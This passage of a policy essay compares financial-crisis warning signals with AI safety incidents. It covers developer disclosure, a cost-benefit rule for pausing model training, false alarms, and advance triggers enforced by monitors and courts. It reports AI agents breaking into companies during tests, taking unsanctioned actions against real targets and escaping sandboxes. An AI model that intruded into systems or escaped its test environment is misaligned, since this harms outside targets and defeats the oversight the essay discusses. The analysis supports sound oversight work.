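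### What finance had and AI lacks

Traders put a public price on subprime bonds in 2007, but the danger of AI agents has no such price, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to tell them. Fischer and Presta (2026) noted in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies still decided what to report, when and how. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked.

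Counts of incidents are hard to compare. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 percent) of its own test. The tests and definitions differed, so these figures cannot show which models are more dangerous or whether the problem is growing.

Bank supervisors could examine a bank's books whenever they chose, even if they asked the wrong questions. No American agency has comparable routine access to AI developers. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that federal law require both testing by the government or licensed organisations and outside assessors with the same access as employees.

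Central banks could also respond within hours and at little cost to themselves, because a bank that borrows against good collateral normally repays with interest. An AI developer that pauses loses time to its rivals. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic said on 30 November it had postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The delay is weak evidence that warning shots work, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it, though he had first called for a slowdown in September after a summer of incidents. Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, but Amodei recommends 60 to 90, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* notes.

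Being open about problems is in one respect easier with AI than with banks. Officials who admit that a bank is weak can start a run on it, but developers who admit that a sandbox is weak do not make agents more likely to escape, provided they stop the test first. Developers therefore have less excuse than officials did for sounding calmer than they are, although a company that has just sold shares to the public has a financial reason to do so.

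### A rule for deciding when to act

The test for making banks hold more capital after a boom also works for AI warnings. Acting is justified when the chance of disaster, times the loss, times the share of the loss that acting would prevent, exceeds the cost of acting. If the loss is 100, half of it is preventable, and acting costs 2, the chance of disaster must be above 4 percent.

Under this rule, an incident matters if it moves the chance of disaster across the threshold. Suppose an official puts the chance at 2 percent before the incident, and the incident is three times as likely in a world heading for disaster as in one that is not. The chance rises to about 5.8 percent, so the official should act. If the incident is only one and a half times as likely, perhaps because a weak sandbox explains most of it, the chance rises to about 3 percent and the official should wait. Whether the official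 should act can therefore depend on whether the agents or the sandbox are blamed for the incident.

The rule gives a different answer for a developer than for the public. Suppose five similar developers could pause at a cost of 0.4 each, and together prevent half of the loss of 100. Each developer would itself suffer only 5 of that loss.

| Who decides, and what they count | Cost | Loss prevented if disaster was coming | Pause if the chance exceeds |
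|---|---|---|---|
| Government, for everyone, all five pause | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| One developer, its own losses, pauses alone | 0.4 | 0.5 | 80% |
| One developer, its own losses, all five pause | 0.4 | 2.5 | 16% |

An agreement among developers would make a pause far more attractive to each of them, but they would still wait too long because most of the loss would fall on other people. This supports Amodei's view that only a law can ensure wide compliance.

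The calculation already accounts for false alarms, because acting costs the same whether or not a disaster was coming. If each warning has a 5 percent chance of preceding a disaster, acting on twenty warnings costs 40 and saves about 50, because about one of them will precede a disaster. Acting on every warning is therefore worthwhile, even though about nineteen of the twenty responses will look like a waste. That share of false alarms is far higher than after credit booms.

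The calculation leaves out credibility. Suppose each false alarm makes people a little less willing to cooperate, so that action prevents a tenth less than before. The threshold then rises from 4 percent to about 6.8 percent after five false alarms and 11.5 percent after ten. Yudkowsky could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm when there was a real fire, yet people keep leaving, probably because it takes only a few minutes and because, as a commenter on his essay suggested, schools drill children to do it. People can keep responding after many false alarms when the response is quick and rehearsed, but probably not when it is a request to Congress or a halt to a whole industry.

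A more serious problem is that nobody knows the chance of an AI disaster. Greenwood and colleagues could count banking crises in 42 countries, but there is no such record of AI disasters. Suppose four advisers put the chance at 0.1 percent and a fifth puts it at 20 percent. The average is 4.08 percent, just high enough to justify acting, while the middle estimate is 0.1 percent, far too low to justify it. An official who thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right should use the average, but then the policy depends on one alarmed adviser's estimate.

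The other numbers are just as uncertain. If the disaster could be permanent, and the loss is therefore 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.04 percent, and no one can tell whether the true chance is above or below that. Action might even increase the danger. Amodei argues against a complete halt to development partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

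Because these numbers are so uncertain, the best measures are those worth taking even if the chance of the loss is low. Reporting every serious incident to an outside body might cost 0.1 percent as much as the loss and prevent only 5 percent of it, but that would be worthwhile if the chance of the loss were above 2 percent. The reports would also provide evidence for the next estimate.

### Triggers agreed in advance

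Officials can also decide in advance how they will respond to specific events. Wilkinson and colleagues propose emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions, with courts and legislatures as a check. These powers would let a government demand data quickly and temporarily restrict an AI system. Financial regulators adopted automatic triggers after 2008, when they began to score large banks on their importance to the financial system. A score above a set level automatically brings closer supervision and a higher capital requirement.

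A trigger partly serves the purpose of Yudkowsky's fire alarm, because whoever stops a test is following a rule and does not have to defend a hunch. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts has this effect.

A trigger should be based on conduct, which is easier to establish than potential harm. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let a court stop a model that threatens to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, according to Inshe TV, a Ukrainian news site. The Hugging Face attack did no major damage, so whether it would have met this test depends on what a judge thought the same agents might do next. A trigger such as "an agent reached the internet from a closed test" would avoid that argument.

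Conduct triggers will often give false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million tests a year, and agents break out in 20 of them. If a monitor catches 19 of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest, it will produce about 100 false alerts, so only about one alert in six will be real. If each false alert stops one test for half an hour, the developer loses only about 50 hours of testing a year. If each one halted training at every company, the rule would not last long. The response should therefore start small and grow only if investigators cannot rule out a real breach. A trigger can also stay on for so long that people stop noticing it, as would have happened from August 2007 with a low warning threshold for the LIBOR–OIS spread.

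A trigger also does little good if the people it binds decide when it applies or change it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI had published a Critical level of danger that called for stronger safeguards. When Platformer asked in July whether the model behind the attack had reached that level, the company did not answer. Anthropic has said it will extend its training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgment itself. Regulators can weaken a rule too, as the FSA did when it let Northern Rock hold less capital weeks before the markets froze.

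Rules must be able to change, because some triggers will turn out to be badly chosen. A developer could publish each trigger, let an outside body decide whether an event has set it off, and give 90 days' public notice before loosening it. The notice period would stop a developer from relaxing a limit in the same week that one of its models crossed it.
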